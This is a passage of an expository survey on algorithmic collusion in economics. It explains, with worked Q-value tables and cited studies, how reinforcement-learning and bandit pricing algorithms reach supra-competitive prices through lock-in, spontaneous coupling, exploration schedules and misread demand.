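Output fell below the Nash level everywhere, including in the two columns where theory rules this out. Whole-number quantities do not explain this, since with two firms every one-shot equilibrium has a total output of 24. Calvano and colleagues, in the account mentioned earlier, say the algorithms without memory or foresight restricted output the most, but that is true only of the markets with four and five firms. With two firms, the patient algorithms with memory restricted it more. The anomaly is that removing memory and patience made so little difference.

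Waltman and Kaymak's algorithms use Boltzmann, or softmax, exploration. They choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's Q-value and T, the "temperature", falls over time. The choice is almost random when T is high and almost greedy when it is low. An action that looks much worse than the best one therefore gets fewer trials than one that looks only slightly worse.

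In the two-price market, if both firms price low, trying the high price appears to cost 0.1. If both price high, and each remembers the low price mainly from periods when both charged it, trying the low price appears to cost 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, one of two high-priced firms tries the low price in about 1.3 per cent of periods, while two low-priced firms both try the high price at once in about 7 per cent. Waltman proves a similar result for two memoryless firms with two possible quantities. As the temperature approaches zero, they spend nearly all their time at the lower output, provided the learning rate is high enough. The result depends heavily on how the algorithm is programmed to explore. With a fixed probability of experimenting, the same kind of algorithm mostly ends up at the Nash output.

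### How a high price gets locked in

An algorithm can also get stuck even if it never explores at random. For example, two firms in the two-price market might play greedily with no memory, δ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.5. Both start with Q-values of 2.1 for the high price and 2.0 for the low one. This is optimistic initialisation, because no price can earn more than 1.

| Period | Both charge | Profit each | Q(high) afterwards | Q(low) afterwards |
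|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 0.6 | 1.35 | 2.0 |
| 2 | Low | 0.1 | 1.35 | 1.05 |
| 3 | High | 0.6 | 0.975 | 1.05 |
| 4 | Low | 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.575 |
| 5 | High | 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.575 |
| 6 | High | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.575 |

From here Q(high) falls towards 0.6 but never reaches 0.575, so neither firm tries the low price again. Undercutting would now earn a firm 1. Each algorithm has tried the low price twice, but its rival did the same both times, so the only profit it has earned from that price is 0.1.

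Identical starting values make it easy for both firms to settle on the high price, but this can also happen when the values differ. Suppose one firm starts with Q-values of 2.2 for the high price and 2.0 for the low one, and the other firm starts with the reverse. In the first eight periods, each firm undercuts the other twice and earns 1 both times. They also price low together in three of those periods, which lowers their estimates for the low price again, and from the ninth period on both always price high. An algorithm can therefore undercut successfully and still misjudge the low price, because its single Q-value for that price mixes profits earned against a high-priced rival with profits earned against a low-priced one.

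Algorithms can also get stuck at the low price. Once an algorithm's Q(high) drops below 0.1, it never prices high again, because the low price always earns at least 0.1. Its rival then learns to price low as well.

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) traces a similar problem to a 1974 paper by Michael Rothschild about a seller that learns about demand by charging prices. The seller revises its view of a price only when it charges that price, so it may settle on the wrong price even if it experiments optimally.

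Chica and colleagues prove that Q-learners with a one-period memory can lock in a high price even if all their Q-values start at zero, which rules out optimistic starting values as the cause. The proof follows a single path on which every firm happens to choose the same high price in every period of exploration. Since no firm ever undercuts, none learns that undercutting is profitable. The probability of that path is positive, but it shrinks as exploration gets longer. The same argument applies to lock-in at the competitive price. The theorem therefore shows that lock-in at a high price is possible, but not that it is likely, a limitation it shares with the folk-theorem results for learners.

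### Learning from prices the firm did not charge

In the worked example, each algorithm learns only about the price it has just charged. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) calls this asynchronous updating and compares it with synchronous updating, in which the algorithm also works out what every other price would have earned in the same period and revises their Q-values.

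Synchronous updating quickly undoes the lock-in. With the same starting values as in the table, both firms price high in the first period, and each calculates that the low price would have earned 1. Q(high) falls to 1.35 and Q(low) to 1.5, so both switch to the low price. In the second period, each calculates that the high price would have earned nothing. From then on, Q(high) falls towards 0 and Q(low) towards 0.1, so Q(low) stays higher and neither firm returns to the high price.

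Asker and colleagues simulated a larger market in which two firms sell an identical product that costs 2 to make. Customers buy one unit in total, from the cheaper firm, if its price is no higher than 10. There are 100 possible prices, and the one-shot equilibria are at 2.03 and 2.13. The algorithms have no memory, ignore future profits and always choose the price with the highest Q-value, but their Q-values start at random between 10 and 20, above any possible profit.

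With synchronous updating, all 100 simulations settled on a price of 2.13 after about 105 periods. With asynchronous updating, they took up to 4,600 periods to settle, and the final prices had a median of 8.34 and a minimum of 5.06. In one run that the paper examines in detail, both firms ended at 8.89 and earned about 3.4 each, although either could have earned about 6.8 by lowering its price one step.

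These results do not depend on the details of the market. Asker and colleagues prove that when algorithms maximise current profit, synchronous updating can settle only at a one-shot Nash equilibrium. Asynchronous updating, given sufficiently varied starting values, can settle at any price on the grid with positive probability. It does so if both algorithms rate that price highest and the profit from sharing the market there is at least as large as their estimates for all other prices. The algorithms then never correct their low estimates for the other prices. They also find the effect when firms choose quantities, as in Waltman and Kaymak's study. The asynchronous algorithms' median price was 5.84, compared with a one-shot Nash price of 4.67 and a monopoly price of 6.

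Synchronous updating requires much more information than asynchronous updating. To calculate what another price would have earned, the algorithm needs the firm's costs, the rival's price and the number of customers each firm would have had at that other price. An asynchronous algorithm needs only the price it charged and the profit it made. Few firms know their demand exactly, but even a shopkeeper knows that a higher price won't bring in more customers, and Asker and colleagues argue that few firms have as little information as an asynchronous algorithm.

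They therefore tested an algorithm that knows only its own costs and sales and that demand doesn't rise with price. Suppose its unit cost is 2 and it sells half a unit at a price of 8. At 9 it would have sold no more than that and earned at most 3.5, so it lowers its profit estimate for 9 if the estimate was above 3.5. At 6 it would have sold at least half a unit and earned at least 2, so it raises its estimate for 6 if the estimate was below 2. These updates were enough to bring all final prices down to between 2.03 and 3.84. Most of the effect comes early, when every low price an algorithm tries also lowers its inflated estimates for higher prices.

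Random experiments helped less. Asker and colleagues let the asynchronous algorithms experiment at a declining rate for 10,000 periods, then made them play greedily until they settled. The median final price was 8.03 on the schedule with the fewest experiments. It was 4.15 on the schedule with the most, still about twice the competitive price, even though each algorithm had tried every price at least 48 times and was still picking at random 40 per cent of the time when the experiments stopped.

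This counts against the simplest version of the view, in which the algorithms only need to try each price more often. What an algorithm learns from trying a price depends on what its rival is doing at the time. Against a rival that picks its price at random between 0 and 10, the most profitable price in this market is 6, far above cost. So when both firms experiment heavily, each learns how to price against a rival that is experimenting. If the experimentation stops abruptly, neither firm has had much practice against a rival that has stopped experimenting.

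Synchronous updating also no longer brings prices down to the one-shot equilibrium level when the algorithms have memory and are patient. At δ = 0.95, on a coarser grid whose highest one-shot equilibrium is 2.51, the median price was 6.25 with synchronous updating and 10, the monopoly price, with asynchronous updating. A synchronous algorithm can calculate the profit an undercut would have earned in the current period, but not what would have followed in later periods.

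In the two-price market at δ = 0.95, for example, pricing high forever is worth 0.6/0.05 = 12. An undercut is worth 1 plus 0.95 times the algorithm's estimate for the state it leads to, so any estimate below about 11.6 keeps the algorithm from undercutting. The estimate may be that low because the rival punishes undercutting or because it is left over from early in learning, and the high price looks the same in either case.

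Asker and colleagues think that much of the increase in price does not come from punishment. The median price for asynchronous algorithms was 8.34 with neither memory nor patience, 8.75 with memory alone and 10 with both. Prices were therefore most of the way from cost to the monopoly price even when retaliation could not matter. But these algorithms had very high starting values, unlike Calvano and colleagues' algorithms.

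### Evidence from simulated electricity trading

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2020) reached a similar diagnosis for a more complicated market. A few firms each run a fleet of batteries for many households and use Q-learning to decide when to buy and sell electricity. The algorithms have data on past market prices and their own payoffs, but not on what their competitors do. Storage makes the problem harder than ordinary pricing because electricity sold now is not available later.

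The algorithms quickly learned to make more than competitive profits at consumers' expense. Abada and Lambin call these outcomes "seemingly collusive" and argue that they could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategies.

Abada and Lambin also looked for ways a regulator could prevent these outcomes. Their early summary of the project, *Algorithms in Power Markets*, reports that adding a player that aimed to maximise social welfare or minimise excess profits had no significant effect. Giving each small battery owner an independent algorithm, instead of letting a few firms manage all the batteries, worked better. So did having a regulated participant, such as the grid operator, trade in the market while the algorithms were still learning, to teach them not to restrict competition.

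The second remedy changes what the algorithms experience before their behavior settles, which fits the idea that they have learned the wrong lesson. But it would probably also stop them from learning to punish. Splitting up the fleets adds competitors, which should lower prices under almost any theory. The remedies are therefore weak evidence about the cause, though they may be useful to a regulator.

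In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) tested the role of exploration more directly. In their theoretical model, two memoryless Q-learners play a prisoner's dilemma. If at some point both rate cooperation above competition, and exploration then fades too quickly, they never learn to compete. If exploration continues forever at a constant rate, they do not end up cooperating. In the simulations, firms with a one-period memory choose quantities. The researchers set the exploration rate at the end of training to 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent, and found less cooperation at higher rates.

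This result has two possible explanations, because the simulated algorithms have a memory. More exploration gives an algorithm more chances to discover that undercutting is profitable, but it also makes real punishment harder to learn. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* points out that no algorithm can learn to collude while its rival prices at random, because random prices don't respond to undercutting and so cannot punish it. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) found that prices set by Q-learners rose late and abruptly, probably once exploration had become rare enough. Either explanation would account for that timing.

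### The reply: random exploration

If the high prices of memoryless algorithms are spurious, those of Calvano and colleagues' patient algorithms might be too. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) reply in *Algorithmic collusion* that the two cases differ in how the algorithms explore. Asker and colleagues relied mainly on optimistic initialisation, under which exploration ends as soon as some price earns at least as much as the algorithm expects from any other. The patient algorithms explore at random, and they continue to do so even then, at a gradually declining rate.

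The reply compares the two methods in nearly the same market, with an identical product, a cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. There are 15 possible prices, and the results are averages over 1,000 simulations. For random exploration, each price's Q-value starts at the average profit it would earn against a rival choosing at random, so the algorithm has no special reason to explore.

| | Optimistic initialisation, greedy play | Random exploration |
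|---|---|---|
| No memory | Well above cost | About 1.07, the first grid price above cost |
| One-period memory, δ near 0 | High | Competitive |
| One-period memory, high δ | Not the point at issue | Over 80% of monopoly profit |

Without memory, the randomly exploring algorithms almost always ended at a price of 1.07, and never more than one price step above it. With 100 possible prices instead of 15, they ended almost exactly at cost. When the researchers combined the two methods, giving more weight to random exploration brought prices closer to cost.

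Calvano and colleagues also forced trained algorithms to undercut their rivals. Rivals that had explored at random punished the undercut when they were patient and had a memory. Rivals that had relied on optimistic initialisation, and had either no memory or a discount factor δ near 0, did not. Prices in these latter cases were high only because the algorithms had not found that undercutting was more profitable.

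The reply concedes that Q-learning can produce high prices without collusion, so a high price alone is not evidence of collusion. The first version of the reply, *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2021), attributed the anomaly to the method of exploration and not to asynchronous updating in itself. The 2023 version makes a smaller concession, that updating many Q-values at once can also prevent the anomaly.

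This leaves patient algorithms with memory. Comparing results across values of δ gives better evidence than comparing algorithms with and without memory, because the table of Q-values stays the same size. If too little exploration were enough to keep prices high, they should also have been high at low δ, but with random exploration they were not. The test is imperfect because δ also changes how quickly new experience displaces old.

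The exploration schedule is another reason for caution. On the stated settings, an algorithm makes only about 2,500 random choices in the whole simulation, or roughly 170 for each of the 15 prices if it has no memory. If the algorithms with memory used the same schedule, as the description implies, they averaged less than one random choice for each of their 3,375 entries, so many of their estimates must rest on very little experience. The reply cites the 2020 study as evidence that such algorithms make only small mistakes, but exploration in that study was usually much more extensive.

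Optimistic initialisation also cannot fully explain the anomaly, because Waltman and Kaymak started all Q-values at zero, well below the profit their firms would earn in the one-shot equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues suggest that the temperature in that study fell too fast for proper learning. But by a rough calculation from its settings, a memoryless firm tries each of its 41 quantities more than a thousand times in the first 100,000 periods. If the firms explored inadequately, it was because they did most of their exploring while their rivals were still choosing nearly at random.

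High starting values can also lead to genuine collusion. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that algorithms with memory and suitably optimistic starting Q-values can move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift, even without random exploration. This strategy cooperates after both players made the same choice and defects after they made different ones, so an undercut leads to one period of low prices. In the two-price market, this makes undercutting unprofitable if δ is at least 0.8. The proof assumes that both players share one table of Q-values, which competing firms would not do.

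Too little exploration explains why a wrong estimate survives, but not why both algorithms make the same mistake. In the worked example, they made it because they kept trying the low price at the same time. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) found that the high prices of memoryless algorithms disappeared when each firm changed its price at its own random moments. "Asynchronous" here refers to when firms change their prices, not to which Q-values they revise.

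## The view that algorithms fall into step without memory or threats

Two independent algorithms can become linked because each one's estimate of the profit from a price depends on what its rival was charging at the time. Suppose two firms in the two-price market mostly charge the same price as each other, whether high or low. Each then records a profit of about 0.6 for the high price and 0.1 for the low one. The profit of 1 from undercutting has little effect on these estimates, because a firm seldom charges the low price while its rival charges the high one. Both firms therefore return to the high price, so their prices continue to match.

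*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) calls this link spontaneous coupling. It could explain why both algorithms make the same mistake, which too little exploration does not explain on its own. Unlike lock-in, it can keep prices high most of the time even if the algorithms never stop experimenting.

### An accidental undercut

Extending the lock-in example shows how the link works. The two firms have no memory, ignore the future and use a learning rate of 0.5. They have settled on the high price, with Q-values of 0.6 for the high price and 0.575 for the low price. Firm A now charges the low price once by chance, and both firms keep learning.

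| Period | A charges | B charges | A: Q(high) | A: Q(low) | B: Q(high) | B: Q(low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low (by chance) | High | 0.600 | 0.788 | 0.300 | 0.575 |
| 1 | Low | Low | 0.600 | 0.444 | 0.300 | 0.338 |
| 2 | High | Low | 0.300 | 0.444 | 0.300 | 0.669 |
| 3 | Low | Low | 0.300 | 0.272 | 0.300 | 0.384 |
| 4 | High | Low | 0.150 | 0.272 | 0.300 | 0.692 |
| 5 | Low | Low | 0.150 | 0.186 | 0.300 | 0.396 |
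| 6 | Low | Low | 0.150 | 0.143 | 0.300 | 0.248 |
| 7 | High | High | 0.375 | 0.143 | 0.450 | 0.248 |

The Q-values are those after each period's update. In period 0, A earns 1 and B earns nothing, so both rate the low price above the high one. Both then price low and earn only 0.1 each, which lowers their estimates for the low price. At least one firm prices low in every period from 0 to 6. Both return to the high price in period 7 and stay there, and Q(high) climbs back towards 0.6.

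After the forced undercut, prices change only because the firms' estimates change, since neither firm can remember last period's prices or give any weight to the next period's profit. Someone who saw only the prices would probably take this for punishment followed by forgiveness. The undercut even looks unprofitable, since A earns 1.4 over periods 0 to 6 and would have earned 4.2 by keeping its price high. If a researcher switched learning off before forcing the undercut, both firms would be back at the high price in period 1, because a memoryless algorithm with fixed Q-values has only one preferred price.

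The outcome of this illustration depends on the numbers. Suppose Q(high) has recovered to 0.6 for both firms and A undercuts by chance again. A's estimate for the low price rises only to 0.57, and B's estimate for the high price falls to 0.3 but stays above its 0.248 for the low one, so both firms price high in the next period. If B undercuts instead, the high price collapses for good. B's estimate for the low price rises to 0.62, so B undercuts for two more periods, and A's Q(high) falls to 0.3, 0.15 and then 0.075. Once it is below 0.1, both firms end up stuck at the low price, as explained earlier.

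### How the estimates move

Banchio and Mantegazza study the mechanism in a prisoner's dilemma with somewhat different payoffs. Each of two players has two dollars and can invest them in a shared pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. Investing counts as cooperation. Not investing earns a player 2 − g dollars more than investing, whatever the other player does, so the gain from defecting shrinks as g approaches 2.

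The players are memoryless Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.05 and a δ of 0.9, and they choose their actions at random in 10 per cent of periods throughout. In simulations of 100,000 periods, they learned to defect when g was low. When g was high, they cooperated most of the time, with irregular spells of mutual defection.

To explain this, Banchio and Mantegazza replace the jagged path of the Q-values with a smooth one. They let the updates come n times as often and make each n times smaller. As n grows, chance averages out, and the Q-values follow a path whose speed at any moment is the average update. For a player with δ = 0, that speed is

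rate of change of Q(a) = α × (probability of choosing a) × (average profit from a − Q(a)).

The probability appears because the algorithm revises only the estimate for the action it takes. With two prices and ε = 0.1, it charges its preferred price in 95 per cent of periods and the other in 5 per cent, so it revises the preferred price's estimate 19 times as often. In the two-price market, the equation gives the following:

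| Both firms prefer | Q(high) moves towards | Speed factor | Q(low) moves towards | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.955 | 0.05 |
| Low | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.95 |

The targets are averages over the rival's random choices. For example, when both firms prefer the high price, a firm that undercuts earns 1 in 95 per cent of cases and 0.1 in the rest, or 0.955 on average.

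If both firms start out preferring the high price, Q(high) soon settles near 0.57. Occasional undercuts are very profitable, so Q(low) slowly rises until it overtakes Q(high) and both firms switch to the low price. Q(low) then falls steeply towards 0.145, while Q(high) hardly changes because the firms rarely try the high price. Q(low) soon drops below Q(high), and both firms switch back to the high price.

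The boundary between cooperating and defecting is the line where the two Q-values are equal. Along part of this line, the Q-values move back towards it from both sides. When updates are very small, the Q-values cannot leave the line there, and they slide along it until they reach a resting point. In the two-price market, the resting point is at about 0.569, where the firms prefer the high price about 95 per cent of the time. In Banchio and Mantegazza's own game with ε = 0.1, the corresponding share is about 86 per cent at g = 1.2 and 99 per cent at g = 1.8.

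### Exploration and starting values

The resting point exists only if the exploration rate is low enough. In Banchio and Mantegazza's game, the condition is

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

The limit is about 10 per cent at g = 1.1 and 67 per cent at g = 1.8. The same calculation for the two-price market gives about 43 per cent. Studies of Q-learning in games usually set ε to 10 per cent or less, so the usual exploration would not remove the high price in many of these games. Above the limit, the algorithms learn to defect from any starting values.

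Below the limit, the outcome depends on the starting values. In the two-price market with ε = 0.1, suppose both firms start out preferring the low price. They end up coupled if Q(high) is still above roughly 0.15 when Q(low) has fallen far enough to meet it. If Q(high) is lower, both keep pricing low. Optimistic initialisation therefore favours coupling. Banchio and Mantegazza checked this prediction at g = 1.8 with 50 runs from each of many starting points. The algorithms cooperated more than half the time in every run from starting points where the equations predict cooperation. They also cooperated in some runs where the equations predict defection.

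These results assume that both players start with the same Q-values, so they always switch together on the smooth path. In an actual run, one switches first, and the other follows once its own high price stops earning anything, as B did in the worked example. Without the assumption, the equations are chaotic, so a tiny difference in starting values leads to a quite different path, and the resting point disappears. Banchio and Mantegazza had to rely on simulation for this case. In one long path they computed, the estimates for the two actions were within half a per cent of each other over 90 per cent of the time. Coupling still occurred from unequal starting values, but less often.

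It can also lead firms to divide a market. In another simulation, two advertisers decided which of three search keywords to bid on. One keyword was worth most to the first advertiser, another to the second, and the third was equally useful to both. Each advertiser did best by bidding on all three, whatever the other did. But in 18 of 50 runs, each learned not to bid on the keyword worth most to the other, which doubled their expected profit from 0.3 to 0.6 per round.

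Banchio and Mantegazza argue that such outcomes should count as collusion, because the algorithms keep prices up systematically and undercutting sets off price wars. The worked example partly supports this view. A firm that undercut in every period would soon face a rival that always priced low, and would earn 0.1 per period instead of 0.6. But this happens only because the rival is still learning, and an algorithm with δ = 0 cannot refrain from undercutting to protect later profit, so under the strict definition the high prices are spurious collusion.

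### Why synchronous updating breaks the link

The cycle depends on Q(high) staying up while both firms price low. Synchronous updating prevents this by revising both estimates in every period, so all the speed factors in the table above become 1. Q(high) then falls towards 0.03 as fast as Q(low) falls towards 0.145, and Q(low) remains the higher of the two. Each update also compares the two prices against the same rival price, and the low price earns more whichever price the rival chooses.

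Banchio and Mantegazza prove a more general version. If an algorithm from a broad class updates all its estimates at the same speed, and one action is always best, it learns that action even if its rivals use other algorithms. The proof requires either that all players keep exploring or that the action is strictly best against everything the rivals might do. A related theorem covers Asker and colleagues' market with 100 prices, where no single price is always best but the firms can rule out all but the lowest prices step by step.

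An algorithm can achieve equal speeds without information about prices the firm did not charge by dividing each update by the probability with which it chose the action, so that rare experiments count for more. This makes the estimates noisier. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a price charged 5 per cent of the time, each new observation of that price would completely replace the old estimate. The theorem describes the smooth path with very small updates, so it does not guarantee good results here.

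### How long the high prices last

Coupling under permanent exploration seems to conflict with the finding by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, described earlier, that algorithms that keep exploring at a constant rate do not end up cooperating. The difference may depend partly on how long the algorithms run. Zhang Xu and Wei Zhao argue in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* that high prices among memoryless algorithms eventually break down, though this can take an extremely long time.

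To simplify the problem, Banchio and Mantegazza hold the exploration rate fixed and let the size of the updates shrink to zero, while Xu and Zhao hold the learning rate fixed and let exploration become very rare. Xu and Zhao's result covers the prisoner's dilemma, price competition between sellers of an identical product, and several kinds of auction.

Without exploration, two firms can stay at any common price forever. Rare experiments move them from one such state to another, and the key factor is the number of experiments each move requires. In the worked example, one chance undercut by B ended the high price for good. Once both firms charge the low price, a single experiment cannot restore the high one, because a firm that prices high alone earns nothing and then rates the high price even lower. Both would have to try the high price in the same period.

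If one experiment has a probability of about ε, two at once have a probability of about ε². As ε shrinks, ε² becomes negligible compared with ε, and the firms spend nearly all their time at the low price. Xu and Zhao prove that a chain of single experiments also leads from any other state to the competitive one when there are many prices. The competitive state is then stochastically stable, meaning that the share of time the firms spend in it does not shrink to zero as experiments become rarer.

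The chain can be very long. In a market with many prices, firms undercut each other step by step until a low price earns less than estimated, and then both jump back up. Each round slightly lowers the inflated estimates for the low prices, but experiments can inflate them again. For example, a price might be so low that it earns 0.05 even with all the customers. At δ = 0.9, charging it forever is worth at most 0.5. But if the algorithm's best Q-value is 6, one trial of this price moves the estimate for that price towards 0.05 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.45, because the update includes the discounted value of returning to the best price afterwards.

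Xu and Zhao describe the process as a random walk, in which some experiments move the firms toward the competitive state and others away from it. In simulations with 100 prices, the time to reach that state grew faster than exponentially with δ, but it became manageable when at least one firm never experimented with unprofitable prices. They conclude that the repeated inflation of the estimates keeps prices high, and that the coupled cycles are only its visible form.

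They also reran Banchio and Mantegazza's game. The continuous-time theory matched the simulations well at the original settings but less well at others:

| Change in settings | Continuous-time theory | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| ε from 0.1 to 0.00001 | More cooperation, and over a wider range of g | Less cooperation for g up to 1.6, and little below that value |
| δ from 0.99 to 0.01 | No change | Much less cooperation for g up to 1.6 |
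| α from 0.05 to 0.005, with ε = 0.00001 | Closer agreement with the theory | Cooperation only from about g = 1.8 |

The last row is the most damaging to the theory, which should become more accurate as the updates get smaller. Xu and Zhao attribute the failures to chance differences between the players. Two players that start alike remain alike on the smooth path, but in an actual run each experiments at its own times, and the differences can accumulate until both players defect, a state they rarely escape. With α = 0.005, the players eventually defected even at g = 1.87, where defecting against a cooperator yields a payoff only 7 per cent higher than cooperating.

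Xu and Zhao's theorem shows that coupling is usually long but temporary, at least under this kind of exploration. It does not imply that memoryless algorithms would start competing soon enough to matter in a real market. At α = 0.05 and ε = 0.00001, each of these simulations lasted a billion periods, or about 9,500 years if firms change their prices every five minutes.

The kind of exploration matters. Arthur Dolgopolov's *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024), as Xu and Zhao describe it, analyses stochastic stability for memoryless players with δ = 0. It extends Waltman and Kaymak's analysis from a learning rate of 1 to any learning rate. Dolgopolov found that under Boltzmann exploration, mutual cooperation is stochastically stable for some payoffs and learning rates.

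As with Waltman and Kaymak's results, the reason is that two firms charging the low price can be more likely to try the high price at the same time than one of two firms charging the high price is to undercut. The number of experiments needed to leave a state is then no longer a good measure of how hard it is to leave. Xu and Zhao's proof excludes this kind of exploration.

### Algorithms that ignore their rivals

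Many pricing programs treat the seller as if it had no competitors. They often use bandit algorithms, which learn only the average profit of each price. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, simulated two such sellers with no production costs. Each seller's demand is

0.48 − 0.9 × own price + 0.6 × rival's price.

The one-shot Nash price is 0.40, and the price that maximises joint profit is 0.80. The sellers choose from 91 prices and observe their own profit with some noise. They use the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, which adds a bonus to each price's average profit and picks the price with the highest total. The bonus is larger for prices the seller has tried less often.

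After two million periods, prices were statistically indistinguishable from the Nash price when observations were very noisy, and from the joint monopoly price when there was little noise. The sellers' prices also moved together much more closely with little noise, and the share of simulations in which they ended within one cent of each other rose from 3 to 69 per cent.

This happens because UCB chooses which prices to try from its past data, not at random. Two identical programs with nearly identical data therefore try the same price at the same time, and each learns what that price earns when its rival charges the same. Noise gives them different data, so their experiments fall out of step. Hansen, Misra and Pai tested this explanation by changing the algorithms. When both sellers instead experimented at random in 1 per cent of periods, prices were competitive at every noise level. When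 one seller used UCB and the other instantly matched its price, prices reached the monopoly level at every noise level.

The random experimenters did not couple, unlike Banchio and Mantegazza's, possibly because a bandit algorithm uses plain averages instead of a fixed learning rate. With plain averages, a new observation counts for more when the price has rarely been charged, which tends to even out the speeds at which the estimates change.

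UCB results may not be typical of bandit algorithms either. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* tested UCB and three other common methods with several demand functions and with equal and unequal firms. Most of the algorithms consistently reached Nash prices within a few rounds, and high prices were rare.

### When misreading demand raises prices

A simpler seller shows why it matters whether prices move together. Suppose each seller estimates how its sales depend on its own price, leaves out the rival's, and charges whatever price looks best. Let r be the amount by which the rival's price has typically risen when the seller's own price rose by 1. A price increase really costs the seller 0.9 units of sales per unit of price. But in the seller's data the rival's price rises as well and brings back 0.6r of them, so the seller estimates a loss of only 0.9 − 0.6r. If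 both sellers make this mistake and their prices settle down, the price is

0.48 / (1.2 − 0.6r).

Hansen, Misra and Pai work out the two extreme cases in their online appendix. At r = 1 the price is 0.80, the monopoly level, because both sellers underestimate how many customers they would lose by raising prices. At r = 0 it is 0.40, the Nash price, even though both sellers still ignore their rival. The formula also gives a price of 0.53 at r = 0.5 and 0.32 at r = −0.5, which is below the Nash price. Ignoring rivals therefore raises prices only when the sellers' past prices have tended to rise and fall together.

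The formula does not explain where r comes from, since the sellers' own choices produce it. In a 2015 study of two sellers of this kind, William Cooper and two co-authors showed how much prices can depend on what the sellers already know. As Hansen, Misra and Pai summarise it, prices converge to the Nash level if the sellers know how sensitive their sales are to their own price and estimate only the overall level of demand. Prices converge to the monopoly level if the sellers know the overall level of demand and estimate only the sensitivity. If the sellers have to estimate both, the prices they reach depend on their starting prices and can be above or below the competitive level.

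That study did not include deliberate price experiments. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) add them, along with noisy demand. They call sellers that ignore competitors' prices "oblivious". Each oblivious seller re-estimates demand after every period and adds a small random amount to the price it estimates to be best.

If these random amounts shrink over time, average prices settle at a level that depends on the chance history of each run, not just on the market's characteristics, because early movements that the sellers happened to share can continue to dominate their data. In simulations where both sellers reduced their experiments at the same pace, most runs ended above the Nash price. When one seller experimented much more than the other, the results clustered around the Nash price, and near-monopoly prices did not appear.

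If the random amounts do not shrink, the independent experiments eventually outweigh the shared movements, r falls to zero, and prices converge to the Nash level. Wu and Zeevi prove this for experiments that are large enough relative to the effect of the omitted prices. Their condition appears much stricter than necessary, since prices also converged in all 18 simulated markets that violated it, most of them by a factor of ten or more. However, the sellers earn less than the Nash profit because the continued experiments keep their prices slightly wrong.

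Other recent work that Wu and Zeevi review also involves shared experimentation. Jackie Baek and colleagues (2026) study firms that choose prices at random for a fixed time and then rely on a demand estimate that leaves out their rivals. They find that prices can end up above the competitive level. Light and Wang (2026) show that if the firms' experiments are correlated, each firm ends up pricing as if its rival would partly follow its price changes. The r in the formula above can be read the same way, since a seller that has only ever raised its price together with its rival will set prices as if the rival always followed.

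## The view that payoffs and noise select the outcome

High prices among memoryless algorithms last only until random experiments disrupt them. The same may be true of algorithms with memory and patience, for which the folk theorem allows both competition and collusion. If two such algorithms never stop experimenting, their experiments will eventually push them out of any equilibrium they reach, and they will spend most of their time in the one that is hardest to leave. Which equilibrium is hardest to leave depends on the payoffs, including S, the profit of a firm that is undercut, even though S does not affect whether grim trigger is an equilibrium.

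This explanation is compatible with learned punishment, since punishment sustains the collusive equilibrium. It adds a reason why algorithms end up colluding in some markets and competing in others when theory allows both outcomes in each.

### The risk of cooperating alone

The idea comes from experiments with people. The measure of risk introduced earlier is the lowest probability of facing a grim-trigger player, rather than one who always defects, at which grim trigger is the better strategy. In terms of the payoffs, it is

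p* = (P − S) / (P − S + G), where G = (R − δP)/(1 − δ) − T.

P − S is the loss from cooperating once (pricing high, in the two-price market) with someone who always defects. G is the gain from continuing to cooperate with a grim-trigger player instead of exploiting that player once. Lowering S increases the loss but does not change G, so cooperation becomes riskier. Defecting is better at probabilities from 0 to p*. This range is the basin of attraction of always defect, and p* is its size.

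Vespa and colleagues fitted the relationship between p* and cooperation to the choices of 996 people in 18 versions of the game, which Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette had collected from earlier experiments. They found that cooperation was low when p* was above one half and rose steadily as p* fell below it.

They then tested the measure in larger groups, where cooperation pays only if everyone cooperates. Adding players or raising the cost of cooperating makes cooperation riskier. At δ = 0.75, p* is 0.33 both for two players who each give up $9 by cooperating and for four players who each give up $1. It is 0.69 both for four players at $9 and for ten players at $1. Cooperation moved in the predicted direction in all four comparisons where p* differed. Where p* was the same, groups sustained cooperation about equally well, although people's first choices fitted the prediction less well.

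In a version of the game where people cooperated less than 1 per cent of the time after the first round, letting them exchange messages beforehand raised the rate to 80 per cent. The messages did not change the payoffs, so uncertainty about the others had held people back.

A Q-learner holds no beliefs about its rival's strategy, but p* may still matter to it because basins of attraction can affect outcomes without beliefs. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, found that populations in which the more successful strategies spread tend to settle on less profitable forms of cooperation, because these have larger basins of attraction.

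### Which payoffs predict cooperation between algorithms

In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2023) looked for a rule that predicts from the payoffs whether two Q-learners will cooperate. The algorithms had a one-period memory and constant learning and exploration rates between 0.01 and 0.1. Schaefer simulated 150,000 combinations of payoffs, δ and learning settings, and ran 100 games of a million periods for each. Grim trigger was an equilibrium in every combination.

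A pair counted as cooperative if its learned strategies returned to cooperation after mutual defection and neither player was exploited more than half the time. Two grim-trigger players do not qualify, because they never return to cooperation.

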